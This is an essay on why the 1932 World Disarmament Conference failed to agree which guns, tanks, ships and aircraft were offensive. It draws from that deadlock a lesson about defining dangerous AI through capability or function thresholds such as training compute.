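# Why classifying weapons as offensive or defensive failed, and what it means for defining dangerous AI

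## The 1932 proposal to ban aggressive weapons, and the question it raises about AI

The World Disarmament Conference, convened by the League of Nations, opened in Geneva on 2 February 1932. About sixty states attended, including the United States and the Soviet Union, which were not League members. In April the delegates agreed in principle to ban the weapons best suited to attack or put them under international control, and they asked technical commissions to identify them. The commissions on land, naval and air armaments could not agree, though a special committee on chemical and bacteriological weapons could. Legislators who want to regulate dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) also have to define what their rules cover, and the technology they are dealing with also has both harmful and legitimate uses.

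### Why the conference met

The promise to disarm dated from the end of the war. In January 1918 the American president, Woodrow Wilson, set out Fourteen Points for a peace settlement. The fourth called for countries to reduce their armaments to the lowest level consistent with domestic safety. Germany accepted the Fourteen Points when it asked for an armistice. Burns and Urquidi (1968), in *Disarmament in Perspective*, read the fourth point as obliging the victors to disarm too. But the Treaty of Versailles of 1919 required Germany to disarm at once, while the members of the League of Nations promised, in Article 8 of its Covenant, to reduce their forces to a level that nobody had yet set.

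By 1932 that arrangement was hard to defend. In a speech recorded in Hansard's *Disarmament policy*, Lord Ponsonby, a pacifist peer, described a general feeling that either the other powers must reduce their arms to Germany's level or Germany must be free to arm up to theirs. The Depression added a financial motive for disarmament. In his *Statement on the General Disarmament Conference* (1932), President Hoover complained that the economic burden of armaments had, if anything, grown since the conference opened.

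A preparatory commission had spent six years drafting a treaty with the figures left blank, and in theory the delegates only had to fill them in. But the main powers wanted different things. France wanted security, because Germany had invaded it twice since 1870 and the 1919 Anglo-American guarantee had lapsed when the United States Senate refused to ratify it. In July 1931 the French government declared that it could reduce its forces only if Britain and the United States offered further commitments (Davies, 2004, *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34*). André Tardieu, the French war minister and soon prime minister, then proposed an international force under the League, to which states would hand over their heaviest bombers.

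Germany wanted equality of rights, and its delegation told the conference that it would reject any treaty whose provisions did not apply equally to all signatories. In principle the other powers could meet this demand by disarming themselves or by letting Germany rearm, and the French feared German rearmament.

Britain and the United States thought they had already done their share, because the naval treaties of Washington (1922) and London (1930) limited their fleets. In a conversation Davies quotes, Hoover told his delegation that its role would naturally be "an inactive one", since the navy was already limited and the army was as small as it could be. Neither government would offer France a new guarantee, but both were willing to discuss cuts, preferably in the weapons of continental armies. In a telegram, Castle (1932), the acting secretary of state, told the American delegation to confine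 its proposal to tanks and heavy mobile guns and to leave bombers and submarines alone for the moment. Nine days later, according to the U.S. Department of State's *List of Papers*, Washington instructed the delegation to discourage any attempt to treat ships and aircraft the same way as land weapons. The British wanted to abolish submarines and regarded their battleships as defensive.

### Banning types of weapon instead of counting them

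Most earlier proposals set quantitative limits on each state's soldiers, ships, aircraft or spending. A Soviet scheme, for instance, would have halved every army of more than 200,000 men. The draft treaty set out tables for the average daily number of troops, a ceiling on annual spending on land weapons, and a total tonnage for each navy. Such limits need a separate figure for every country, and each figure can start a dispute over rank. They can also leave out the weapons a neighbour fears most. The German delegation objected that a cap on spending would not affect the heavy guns armies already had in service or in store.

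Qualitative disarmament bans a whole class of weapon, or places it under international control, and applies the same rule to everyone. The idea was about two years old when the conference met. Its chief promoters were Lord Robert Cecil, a leader of the British peace movement, and Captain Basil Liddell Hart, a military writer who advised him.

The argument starts from the defender's advantage in the First World War, when infantry with trenches, barbed wire and machine guns stopped attack after attack. To break through such a line quickly, an invader needs heavy guns that can move with the army, tanks to cross the trenches, and bombers to strike behind the front. If every state gives up those weapons and keeps the rest, an attack on a prepared frontier should fail. Each country would then be safe behind its own defences, without having to outnumber its neighbour or rely on an ally, and a surprise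 attack would no longer be worth trying. Franklin Roosevelt, who succeeded Hoover in 1933, gave the most confident version of this argument when he told the world's governments that, without such weapons, "defences automatically will become impregnable".

The argument also appealed to Washington and London because it offered France security without an American or British guarantee. Hugh Gibson, the acting head of the American delegation, advised his government in March that offensive weapons were the key to the whole question of security. On 11 April he put the case to the General Commission, the conference's main political body. Papers Past's *10,000-Ton Limit* reports him saying that security would return only when governments had restored to defence "that superiority over aggression which the world formerly enjoyed". He proposed abolishing tanks, heavy mobile guns and poison gas. According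 to a summary on the online archive ibiblio, he also made the legal argument that nearly every government had pledged not to wage aggressive war, and so should be ready to give up the weapons made for it.

Tardieu doubted that such a pledge would hold. According to the Dominion's *Prohibited Arms* (1932), he asked whether a state that went to war in breach of the Kellogg Pact, the 1928 treaty renouncing war, would not also use the prohibited weapons. He then looked at the German delegates and remarked that some friends had invented a pocket battleship, and that someone might one day invent a pocket gun. The pocket battleship was the *Deutschland*, which German engineers had designed to be unusually powerful within the tonnage allowed by the Treaty of Versailles.

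### The Versailles list

The Treaty of Versailles already contained a list of aggressive weapons. It denied Germany tanks, submarines, poison gas and any air force, restricted its field army to 77 mm guns and 105 mm howitzers, and limited its new armoured ships to 10,000 tons. The German proposals of February 1932 applied much of this to all states, including the same two calibre limits for artillery outside fortresses. When the naval commission later asked which ships were offensive, the German delegation replied that the treaty had already settled the question, since its terms had been chosen expressly to prevent German aggression. The reply appears in the conference's record, the League of Nations' *Conference for the Reduction and Limitation of Armaments* (1932).

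The same record contains the Italian and French proposals. The table sets them beside the Versailles terms and Gibson's motion of 11 April.

| Weapon | Versailles terms for Germany | Italy, February 1932 | United States, 11 April 1932 | France, February 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy artillery | No field guns above 77 mm or howitzers above 105 mm | Abolish | Abolish if mobile | Long-range batteries only for states that will lend them to the League |
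| Tanks | None | Abolish | Abolish | Keep, and contribute some to League forces |
| Bombers | No air force at all | Abolish | Not in the motion | Transfer the heaviest to the League |
| Battleships | New armoured ships up to 10,000 tons | Abolish, together with submarines | Not in the motion | Above 10,000 tons or with guns over 8 inches, only for states that will lend them |
| Submarines | None | Abolish, together with battleships | Not in the motion | Above a tonnage to be fixed, only for states that will lend them |
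| Poison gas | None | Abolish | Abolish | Forbid gas shells and bombs |

The lists overlapped a good deal, which made the project seem practicable. *Report of the Bureau Adopted by the General Commission* (Benes, 1932) noted that memoranda from Afghanistan, China, Denmark, Sweden and Turkey also asked for the abolition of aggressive arms or of particular heavy weapons. The Versailles precedent was convenient, but applying it to every country meant conceding Germany's claim to equality, and France had the most heavy weapons to lose.

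### The resolutions of 22 April 1932

The French opposed Gibson's motion, and the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, looked for a text that could pass. *Letter from Seán Lester to Joseph P. Walshe* (1932), written by the Irish delegate to the head of the Irish foreign ministry, reports that the British said they wanted to show some progress while avoiding the fate of the American proposal. Simon's draft therefore approved only the principle of selecting certain classes of weapon for prohibition, "without prejudice" to other proposals, and named no weapons. Lester thought this vagueness might allow the French to accept it.

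Lester reported on 21 April that the draft had very general support except from France and some states under its influence. Tardieu hurried to Geneva, where he objected that the text would push aside his plan to put heavy weapons at the League's disposal. Simon added a reference to internationalisation but explained that this did not mean Britain endorsed it. With that change, the commission agreed unanimously, according to Papers Past's *Disarmament Conference*.

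The General Commission adopted two resolutions on 22 April, and Hansard (1932), the record of the British Parliament, prints both. The first approved the principle of qualitative disarmament. It defined this as the selection of "certain classes or descriptions of weapons" whose possession or use a general treaty would either prohibit absolutely to all states or internationalise. The second told the "competent special commissions" to examine the whole range of land, sea and air armaments and to pick out the weapons that met any of three criteria:

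- those whose character is "the most specifically offensive";
- those "most efficacious against national defence";
- those "most threatening to civilians".

A weapon could qualify under any one of the three criteria, because the resolution joined them with "or". The first two concern the contest between attacker and defender, and the third concerns the threat to civilians. Some of this language was familiar to the delegates from the French plan of February, which had described bombing aircraft as the most specifically offensive arm and the most threatening to civilians. The resolution did not define "offensive", and it gave no measure, such as calibre or tonnage, for ranking weapons.

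That work went to the Land, Naval and Air Commissions, where committees of military experts advised the national delegations. This made some sense, since the politicians had settled the principle and what remained looked technical. Spain had earlier suggested that the conference decide by majority which arms were aggressive, and fix criteria such as calibre and mobility after hearing experts. The resolution of 22 April instead asked the commissions to select the weapons before governments had agreed what made a weapon aggressive. The General Commission adjourned to wait for the reports. The Naval Commission began work on 26 April, and on 10 May the General Commission set up the separate committee on chemical and bacteriological weapons.

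### The question for AI

A law on dangerous AI also has to define what it covers. This is usually a model, the trained program at the core of an AI system. A model consists largely of numbers, often many billions of them. During training, a developer's computers adjust these numbers step by step, using large collections of text, images or other data, until the program gives useful results. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. The developer or an outsider can then run an evaluation, a test of what the model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can find security flaws in software. That ability is dual use because it can help people either repair the flaws or exploit them.

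Nobody can measure danger directly, so a rule often relies on a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for it. Drink-driving laws, for example, are meant to keep impaired drivers off the road, but the police measure alcohol in the blood. The alcohol level is the proxy, and the level at which the offence begins is the threshold. At Geneva, the calibre of a gun and the tonnage of a ship were proxies for offensive power. Lawmakers in the European Union and California have similarly used training compute as a sign that a model may be unusually capable.

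Two kinds of definition recur in AI law. A capability-based definition covers a system because of what it can do, whether tests show this or the law presumes it from a proxy. Similarly, rules that require a special licence for powerful motorcycles apply even to an owner who never rides fast. A function-based definition covers a system because of the purpose for which someone makes, sells or uses it, just as a car needs a taxi permit when it carries paying passengers but not when it takes the owner's children to school. The 1932 proposal raises the questions of whether either kind of definition can separate dangerous AI from useful AI when the same abilities serve both, and whether the companies and governments bound by a definition can shape it to suit themselves.

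## How the committees on guns, tanks, ships and aircraft deadlocked

The Land and Naval Commissions took up the three criteria on 26 April 1932. By 8 June all three technical commissions had reported, but none had produced an agreed list of offensive weapons. The Naval Commission finished first, on 27 May. *Disarmament Overtures* (Hawera Star, 1932) described its report as inconclusive, and most of the report consisted of statements by rival groups of delegations. The Land Commission agreed on the heaviest siege guns but not on any tank. The Air Commission agreed on how to weigh an aeroplane, but not on the weight at which one became offensive.

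To save time, the Land Commission looked only at weapons that governments had already proposed to restrict, which left it with artillery, armoured vehicles and certain fortifications. Poison gas was also on its list until the General Commission gave that subject to a special committee, which reported on 31 May (Rutgers, 1932, *Report to the General Commission*). The Land Commission also merged the first two criteria, because it considered a land weapon specifically offensive if it was especially effective against national defence. It then sent technical questions to a committee of experts, on which every delegation could have a seat.

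### Artillery

The experts worked out the calibre (the inside width of the barrel) a gun needs to destroy each kind of target, drawing partly on the artillery manuals of various states. An invader facing a fortified frontier must destroy at least some of its main fortifications, and thicker concrete requires a heavier shell. A 155 mm shell weighing 43 kg, for example, penetrated only 45 cm of concrete.

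| Target | Gun needed |
|---|---|
| Fort with about 2 m of concrete, or built under rock | Over 320 mm, with a shell over 500 kg |
| Fort with about 1 m of concrete or more than 2 m of earth | About 250 mm, with a shell of about 200 kg |
| Weaker permanent works | From 105 mm to about 250 mm, depending on the shell and the cover |
| Most trenches and field works | About 150 mm to 220 mm |
| Lightly protected troops and positions | Up to about 100 mm |

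On 23 May the Land Commission unanimously adopted a text based on these figures. The commission found that all artillery could serve both attack and defence, but that a gun's offensive capacity grew with its power and range. It found that the mobile guns most threatening to national defence were those that could destroy strong permanent fortifications. This required a calibre of about 250 mm or more for works of medium strength, and over 320 mm for the strongest.

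The delegations disagreed about guns between about 100 and 250 mm. This range included the most common calibre, about 150 mm, which could wreck trenches but not a modern fort. Some delegations thought artillery became threatening above about 100 mm, others above 155 mm, and others above 220 mm. Still others thought guns in this range were more necessary for national defence than dangerous to it. The Germans, who were limited to 77 mm field guns by the Treaty of Versailles, added that by "about 100 mm" they meant 77 mm and over.

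The commission did not record who belonged to which group, but some governments gave their figures elsewhere. The Soviet delegation wanted the line at about 100 mm. The British government proposed abolishing mobile guns above 155 mm, in a statement printed in Hansard's *HC Deb 07 July 1932 vol 268 cc625-6* (1932). Papers listed by the U.S. Department of State show that the U.S. government had settled on the same limit by 2 April.

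Some delegations doubted that one figure could fit every country, so a compromise figure would not have settled the argument. They argued that the limit should be lower where the defender was weaker. A 105 mm gun can do little to thick concrete, for instance, but it may be decisive against a country that has no forts. Others thought the limit also depended on the guns on the other side, the protection of the targets, and who was attacking whom. A defender who counter-attacks an invader dug in on its territory, for example, also has to destroy trenches.

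General van Tuinen, the Dutch expert, tried to get round that last difficulty. He argued that concrete takes four or five weeks to harden, so an invader could not build concrete shelters in time on land it had just occupied. A defender driving the invader out would therefore meet only improvised earthworks, and would need nothing bigger than a 155 mm gun with a 45 kg shell. A heavier gun would be useful only against works a country had built on its own soil, which he regarded as purely defensive. This argument gives a reason for choosing one number over another, but it assumes the defender counter-attacks within weeks. In the First World War, the German army held its lines in northern France for years.

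Eight delegations, including those of Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union, objected to any discussion of what a defender needs. They said the resolution of 22 April was about which weapons were dangerous, not which were useful for defence.

The commission's finding applied to mobile artillery, but the experts reported that armies could generally make fixed guns, such as those in fortresses, interchangeable with mobile ones. Conversion would take a few hours if the mobile mounts already existed, or two or three months if a country with a developed metal industry had made no preparations. A treaty that banned heavy mobile guns but allowed fixed ones would therefore have let states keep many of the same barrels. The commission passed this question back to the General Commission.

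The third criterion, the threat to civilians, turned into a dispute about how deep a battlefield is. If armies fight within 15 km of the front, a gun that fires further is probably hitting towns, but if reserves with lorries can wait 50 km back and still join the battle within hours, it may be hitting troops. Six delegations, including the German, Italian and Soviet, put the depth at 15 to 20 km. Eighteen others, including the British, French and American, put it at about 20 km but said it could reach 50 km with motorised reserves and supply dumps.

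Some delegations therefore classed guns over 105 mm with an effective range above 15 km as the most menacing to civilians. They conceded that some military targets, such as railway stations and arms factories, lay further back. But since nobody could say where such targets stopped, they thought civilian safety should come first beyond 15 km. Others named guns over 200 mm with a range above 25 km. Still others wanted to count only guns built to fire beyond the 50 km zone, but the experts noted that no current model had such a range.

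The delegations could not agree even on whether fortresses were defensive. The German delegation argued in a paper that a fortress close to the frontier is offensive if troops can assemble there and cross quickly, and if its guns can fire into the neighbouring state. The Belgians replied that a fortress cannot invade anybody, and that a state planning an attack would spend its money on a field army instead. The Italians took a middle position, arguing that fortresses are defensive where both neighbours have about the same number, and become offensive as one side's fortifications grow weaker or disappear. The British said that the German plan was really about where a country might station its troops and guns. The commission forwarded the papers without a conclusion.

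### Tanks, armoured cars and tractors

Before the delegations could restrict tanks, they had to define them. The experts described both tanks and armoured cars as armed, armoured, self-propelled vehicles. Tanks were better at crossing rough ground and trenches, usually because they ran on tracks, but some armoured cars could now also leave the road. The experts concluded that they could not draw a precise technical distinction between the two.

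In a telegram to Washington on 31 May (*500.A15A4 Land Armaments/91*), Gibson called this reply "verbose, indeterminate and inconclusive" and blamed the experts' political concerns. The American delegation feared that a treaty would have to treat tanks and armoured cars alike, making tanks harder to abolish. Belgium, Brazil and Germany supported the American complaint, while France and Spain said nobody could tell the two vehicles apart.

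Many delegations thought they could distinguish tanks from armoured cars well enough without a perfect definition. A tank is built to cross broken ground and overcome battlefield obstacles, while an armoured car has wheels, keeps mainly to roads, and is useful for reconnaissance but not for attacking a prepared position. Some delegations suggested that a conventional definition would do, provided governments could tell from it what they had to give up. The sceptics replied that the real difference lay in how a vehicle was used, and that without effective inspection an army could design a vehicle for one purpose and use it for another. The only class they thought they could define clearly was armoured cars with no tracks and at most four wheels, only two of them driven by the engine, that could not leave the road.

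The delegations also disagreed about which tanks met the criteria. Many wanted to include all of them, because tanks make a surprise attack much easier. They admitted that infantry in lorries could also surprise an enemy, but considered tanks incomparably more dangerous. Ditches, concrete blocks and mines could protect a fort, they argued, but tanks could still help infantry attack the troops between forts, and a government could not lay a complete belt of obstacles across farmland in peacetime. Countries without anti-tank weapons had even more to fear. These delegations accepted that a defender might sometimes use tanks, but thought the benefit was smaller than the threat.

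Britain and a second large group of delegations drew the line by weight. They agreed that a fast armoured force might deliver a knock-out blow at the start of a war, before the defender had manned its forts or dug trenches, but argued that armoured cars and converted commercial vehicles could do this too. Speed, armour, guns and the ability to cross obstacles all affect a vehicle's weight, so the delegations treated weight as the best single measure of its power. Tanks above about 20 to 25 tons would meet the criteria, because they could crush obstacles and cross wide trenches. Medium tanks of about 10 to 20 tons were valuable for counter-attacks on troops who had broken through, and tanks below 10 tons were scouting vehicles.

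According to British figures, a tank of about 35 tons could cross a gap of 2.4 to 3 metres, one of 16 tons could cross 2.2 metres in favourable conditions, and one below 10 tons could cross no more than 1.5 metres. The other experts were less sure that light tanks were harmless. They said even light tanks could usually cross trenches and break through ordinary barbed wire, and cited a claim that 7-ton tanks had been effective against strongly organised positions. The British dissented, saying this was true only where shellfire had already damaged the trenches. In July, according to Hansard, their government added that a small volunteer army needed light tanks to make up for its lack of men.

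France wanted only tanks above 70 tons to count as offensive. The French argued that no ordinary field tank could assault a modern fort of even medium strength, so only a tank specially built to do so was offensive. They expected such a tank to weigh at least 100 tons, but set the limit at 70 to allow for technical progress. Below that weight, they saw no technical reason to treat tanks differently from other weapons. They argued that defenders needed tanks for counter-attacks, especially when they did not know exactly where the enemy was and could not support their infantry with artillery. Anti-tank guns also worked better from prepared positions than on the move, so attacking troops would be more vulnerable to the defender's tanks than the defender would be to theirs.

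The French also objected to weight as a measure. They argued that a very heavy tank that could hardly leave its prepared routes might serve as a mobile fortress and block a breach in the line, a strictly defensive task. Enemy anti-tank guns might also force an army to build heavier tanks just to protect the crews. This argument was hard to reconcile with a limit set by weight, and Gibson remarked that the French had previously seemed to regard medium tanks as offensive and very heavy ones as defensive.

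Each weight limit follows from a different idea of what tanks would attack. A tank must weigh 70 tons or more to attack a modern fort and perhaps 20 to 25 tons to attack a trench system, but even a very light tank can cross an unmanned frontier. The delegations were partly arguing about which of these attacks would decide the next war, and the experts could not settle that by measuring tanks.

The experts agreed more about the threat tanks posed to civilians. Tanks fire at short range and usually at targets the crew can see, so the experts thought them less likely than artillery or aircraft to kill civilians by accident. Some delegations that wanted to include all tanks still considered them a danger to civilians, because they could penetrate deep into a country and terrify its population.

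Civilian vehicles made any ban on tanks harder to enforce. The experts reported that many countries had large numbers of vehicles, some with tracks, which factories could turn into tanks or armoured cars. Bullet-proof plate took a long time to make, but thicker sheets of mild steel would do in an emergency. With favourable conditions and advance preparation, mass production of improvised tanks could begin within three weeks, and of armoured cars within a week to ten days. The tanks would be worse than purpose-built ones, partly because they would probably have no turret and so could not fire in every direction. The armoured cars would be nearly as good as purpose-built ones, since their main job was reconnaissance.

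Some delegations concluded that restricting light tanks and armoured cars was pointless, and others extended the argument to all armoured vehicles. They said a ban would favour countries with a strong metal industry. It might also encourage governments to promote tractors with features that had a respectable peaceful use but were really meant to make conversion easier. Other delegations thought this greatly exaggerated the importance of the farm tractor, which would always fight less well than a tank. Poland asked that any restriction on tanks come with measures to stop countries from converting tractors for military use or making tanks in tractor factories. That would have extended the treaty from armies to a large part of civilian industry.

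### One gun and one tank under every rule

The table below applies the proposals to a 155 mm gun and to the 16-ton tank from the British figures. It names a government only where that government's own statement fits the rule.

| Weapon | Proposed rule | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| 155 mm gun | Can destroy strong permanent forts, from about 250 mm (unanimous) | No |
| 155 mm gun | Threatens defence above about 100 mm (Soviet Union, Germany) | Yes |
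| 155 mm gun | Threatens defence above 155 mm (Britain, United States) | No, exactly at the limit |
| 155 mm gun | Threatens defence above 220 mm | No |
| 155 mm gun | Guns between about 100 and 250 mm are more necessary for defence than threatening to it | No |
| 155 mm gun | Threatens civilians above 105 mm with a range over 15 km | Yes, if it has the range |
| 155 mm gun | Threatens civilians above 200 mm with a range over 25 km | No |
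| 16-ton tank | All tanks (Soviet Union, United States) | Yes |
| 16-ton tank | Tanks from about 20 to 25 tons (Britain) | No |
| 16-ton tank | Tanks from 70 tons (France) | No |

Nobody disputed the diameter of the gun's barrel or the weight of the tank, but the three sets of rules led to different results. A government would have scrapped both weapons under the Soviet rules, kept both under the British rules, and kept only the gun under the American rules.

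The Land Commission adopted its report on 7 June. The delegations had agreed about guns powerful enough to destroy forts, so the Auckland Star's *Land Armaments* (1932) exaggerated slightly when it reported that they could not agree on whether any land weapon was offensive. The Soviet delegation protested that the commission had listed opinions instead of answering the question.

### The Naval Commission rewrites the question

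Before the Naval Commission could begin, its members had to argue about what the General Commission meant by "specifically offensive". Some delegations thought it referred to a sudden attack on another country's territory, so the test would be whether a ship helped the aggressor more than the victim. They warned that the problem would become insoluble if the test covered every offensive operation in a war. Others replied that any warship is offensive when an aggressor uses it and defensive when the victim does. Still others refused to limit national defence to resisting invasion, because defence was a much wider problem that nobody had yet defined.

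The commission dealt with this by passing its own resolution. It found that nearly all naval weapons were both offensive and defensive to some extent. It also considered it very difficult, "if not impossible, from a purely technical point of view", to define criteria for deciding which character was the main one, since this varied with each country's circumstances. It then asked instead which weapons, by their particular nature, would be most likely to bring quick success to a state that had either made armed aggression its policy or simply gone on the offensive against another country.

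The new wording was useful because speed gave the delegations something to compare. But it also let each government choose between (a) and (b) and treat the first two criteria as one. Two governments could now give different answers without contradicting each other, since they might be answering different questions. The Soviet delegation rejected the whole exercise and wanted the commission to apply the three criteria directly and give its answers in figures.

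### Ships, submarines and mines

The commission tried and failed to find a single text for each type of ship. The table gives seven powers' answers on the three main types, with "capital ships" meaning battleships and battle cruisers.

| Power | Capital ships | Aircraft carriers | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Meet none of the criteria | Depends on the aircraft they carry | Threaten civilians, but are not specifically offensive |
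| United States | Meet none | Meet none | Meet all three |
| Japan | Meet none | Offensive | Meet none |
| France | Meet all three above a tonnage it did not state | Not offensive, leaving bombers aside | Meet none |
| Italy | Meet all three | Meet all three | Offensive only if there are no capital ships |
| Germany | Meet all three above 10,000 tons with guns over 11 inches | Meet all three | Offensive, according to the Treaty of Versailles |
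| Soviet Union | Meet all three above 10,000 tons with guns over 12 inches | Meet all three | Meet all three |

No two of these powers gave the same set of answers. Britain, the United States, Japan and Australia defended capital ships in a joint statement. They argued that such ships could not operate effectively without other types of vessel, were among the least efficient weapons for attacking merchant shipping on their own, and were the backbone of defence for countries with long coasts or distant sea routes. They added that this was true in both sense (a) and sense (b) of the new question.

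Italy also had great maritime interests, vital sea routes and very long coastlines to defend, and its security depended on its fleet. But it concluded that capital ships met all three criteria, though they threatened civilians only indirectly.

Seventeen delegations, including the French, German and Soviet, said that a capital ship became more offensive as its tonnage and the calibre of its guns increased, and that above certain limits it met all three criteria. This could have been the basis of a rule, but the delegations did not agree on the limits. Spain and Romania proposed 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, while Germany and the Soviet Union proposed higher gun limits. France said only that the limit should be the tonnage a ship needs for sufficient protection against current methods of attack, which meant that the limit would rise as those methods improved.

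The German limit would have spared the pocket battleship *Deutschland*, which carried 11-inch guns and officially displaced 10,000 tons. In an exchange reported by Time, the French delegate Charles Dumont called the pocket battleship "definitely offensive". The German delegate, Baron von Rheinbaben, responded by asking about the big ships that had blockaded German ports during the war. Italy warned that a lower limit on size and guns would lead navies to build a new type of fast armoured ship and start another race.

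The British, Australian and Argentine delegations argued that an aircraft carrier was merely a floating aerodrome. They said that whether it was offensive depended on its aircraft, and therefore on what the Air Commission decided. The Americans said that carriers scouted for the fleet and could not carry enough aircraft to attack a coast defended from land. Fifteen delegations disagreed, because a carrier brings distant targets within reach of bombers. Removing the bombers would not help much, since most reconnaissance aircraft could also drop bombs. Japan stressed the risk of surprise attacks and added that carriers, as a new weapon, "may serve destructive purposes as yet unforeseen".

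Britain and the United States disagreed about submarines. The Americans associated aggression with secret preparation and sudden attack, and thought the submarine better suited to both than any other naval weapon. The British did not believe that submarines could quickly break down a country's defence. The two governments agreed only about the danger to civilians. A submarine has no room for the crew of a ship it sinks, cannot spare sailors to take a captured vessel to port, and is vulnerable on the surface, so its commander must often choose between letting merchant ships go and breaking the rules of war.

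France, Italy and seven other states replied that the way submarines were used in the last war had resulted from orders, not from their construction. A captain given lawful orders would obey them in a submarine as in any other ship. They called the submarine the best defence of small and medium navies, and said that abolishing it would widen the gap between weak and strong. Eight delegations, including the Dutch and Swedish, tried to separate large submarines from small ones. Spain proposed a limit of 1,000 tons and Portugal one of 1,200, but Japan said it needed a maximum of at least 2,000. France and Italy rejected size as a test because a small submarine could be as effective as a large one in narrow waters.

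The commission came closest to agreement on contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. It decided that they were not especially effective against national defence, but that they put civilians in very serious danger if laid outside a coastal zone. It considered the same mine a legitimate means of defence close to shore. It did not fix the zone's width. France and Romania proposed the range of modern naval guns, which Germany thought too far to protect civilians. Britain and the Netherlands wanted the text to refer to the open sea instead. Four delegations, including the British and American, would accept a ban only if submarines were also abolished, because mines were an effective defence against submarines.

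The commission gave no opinion on river gunboats. Hungary wanted to class those above 250 tons with guns over 105 mm as offensive on European rivers. Poland, Romania and Yugoslavia considered them floating batteries for defending estuaries and deltas. The other delegations pointed out that such boats also existed on other continents, and the commission decided it lacked the necessary information.

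### Aircraft

In the Air Commission, Germany proposed that all military aviation met all three criteria. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Air Armaments* (1932) reports that the German delegate relied here too on the Treaty of Versailles. The delegation also argued that every military aircraft was a threat to a country with no fighters and no anti-aircraft guns.

The German motion classed an aircraft as military if it carried military markings, had fittings for weapons, was built for the armed forces, belonged to a force's equipment, or was flown under orders by a military pilot. None of these criteria measured performance. The commission rejected the motion by 22 votes to 7. It then adopted the weaker statement that all air armaments could serve offensive purposes to some extent, "without prejudice to the question of their defensive uses". Italy tried to remove that qualification and lost by 18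 votes to 12.

The delegations agreed that how dangerous an aircraft was depended on its useful load, meaning everything it could carry beyond its unladen weight, and its ability to reach the target. They also agreed unanimously that bombing from the air was a grave threat to civilians. Some therefore wanted to name bombers as the offensive type, but the commission found that it could not, because several important countries used exactly the same aeroplanes in both bombing and scouting units.

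A technical study based on a French questionnaire showed that the useful loads aircraft needed for different tasks overlapped. Aircraft needed to carry 5,000 to 6,000 kg to do serious damage to permanent fortifications, 4,500 to 5,000 kg to defend a coast against a fleet, and 3,000 to 6,500 kg for long-distance scouting. Setting a lower load limit would not protect cities, because any aircraft that could carry some load besides its pilot could drop incendiary bombs on them. The heaviest civil aircraft could also lift more than the heaviest military ones, about 27,000 kg compared with about 15,000 kg.

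Useful load was hard to regulate directly, so the delegations looked for proxies. All accepted unladen weight, the weight of the aeroplane without crew, fuel, oil, cooling liquid or military equipment. They disagreed about whether to add wing area and horse-power, and each side had a sound objection to the other's proposal. Eighteen delegations thought unladen weight was enough. They said that wing area and especially horse-power were easy to change, and that nobody had a satisfactory definition of horse-power. Twenty-one delegations wanted to add both measures, because a stronger engine or a different wing could raise an aeroplane's useful load without changing its unladen weight.

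The most careful attempt at a rule came from Belgium, Mexico, the Netherlands, Portugal, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Wanganui Chronicle's *Disarmament* (1932) reports that in late May the Belgian delegate had suggested treating aeroplanes of 1,500 kg, or with engines of 550 horse-power or more, as offensive. The seven states examined a large number of aeroplanes in service and reached three conclusions:

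- Above an unladen weight of 1,500 to 1,600 kg, almost all aeroplanes met all three criteria. Seaplanes could weigh 300 to 400 kg more.
- No aeroplane met them if it was within all of three limits: 600 kg, 200 horse-power and 25 square metres of wing.
- Between these limits, no simple rule could identify the offensive aeroplanes with certainty.

An aeroplane of 1,000 kg fell into the uncertain zone. So did one of 500 kg with a 250 horse-power engine, because exceeding any one of the lower limits was enough. The proposal had the advantage that it was based on real aircraft and identified where the evidence was inconclusive. A treaty could still have banned the heaviest aircraft and allowed the lightest, if governments could agree on what to do with the rest.

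The delegates could not agree even on the upper weight limit for aircraft. Switzerland and China preferred 1,200 kg. Italy wanted to include nearly all aeroplanes with two or more seats, and proposed a sliding scale of horse-power to wing area for single-seaters. France also favoured an upper and a lower limit, but would have let air forces keep aircraft between the two if they promised to lend them to the League. It reserved the right to supply the figures later. The Dutch warned that an air force could divide its bombs among many small aeroplanes, so limiting the weight of each aeroplane would not limit the total weight of bombs used in an attack.

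### Obstacles common to all three commissions

The Air Commission adopted its report on 8 June, and the conference's steering committee, the Bureau, was due to consider the reports on 14 June, according to the League of Nations' *Conference for the Reduction and Limitation of Armaments Journal* (1932). Several difficulties had come up in every commission:

- The same weapon served attack and defence. Nineteen delegations in the Air Commission wanted to record that the aircraft most effective against another country's defence might also be the most effective for one's own. Twenty-two thought it unnecessary to say so, but did not deny it.
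- The danger depended on the country facing the weapon. Hungary pointed out that its capital lay a few kilometres from the frontier, and Poland that carriers mattered most in narrow waters. Bolivia said that figures for aircraft were of little use at an average altitude of 4,000 metres.
- The danger also depended on other weapons. The British judged carriers by their aircraft, the Italians judged submarines by the presence of capital ships, and several navies would give up mines only if submarines went too.
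- Offensive power increased by degrees. Delegations that accepted calibre or tonnage as a measure still had to choose a threshold, and chose different ones.
- Proxies left room for evasion, because armies could remount fortress guns, armour tractors and put stronger engines in light aeroplanes.
- Delegations disagreed about the question itself, in particular whether a weapon's value to a defender should count in its favour.

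## The view that no weapon is offensive in itself

One explanation of the deadlock is that the commissions were looking for a property that weapons do not have. The experts could measure a gun's calibre and a tank's weight, but whether either weapon helps an attacker more than a defender depends on the enemy's forces, the ground, the other weapons present and how both armies fight. If this explanation is right, a committee of disinterested engineers would have failed too.

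Major-General J. F. C. Fuller, a British theorist of tank warfare, took this position as the commissions were finishing their reports. He published an article called "What is an Aggressive Weapon?" in June 1932 and another on "the Absurdity of Qualitative Disarmament" in 1933. Biddle (1989), in *The State of Knowledge on the Determinants of Offensiveness and Defensiveness*, reports that Fuller thought it meaningless to label individual weapons offensive or aggressive in a treaty. Marion Boggs published a book on the same problem in 1941, *Attempts to Define and Limit “Aggressive” Armament in Diplomacy and Strategy*, and since the late 1970s political scientists have argued about the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy attack is relative to defence.

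### Attackers defend and defenders attack

A defender who never strikes back will eventually lose. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in the 1830s, called a wholly passive defence absurd. In his account, both sides attack and defend, since the defender waits and then strikes, while the attacker strikes and then has to hold what he has taken. Fuller agreed, calling defence without counter-attack "merely delayed suicide". A tank that carries an invader across a trench can therefore also help the defender retake it.

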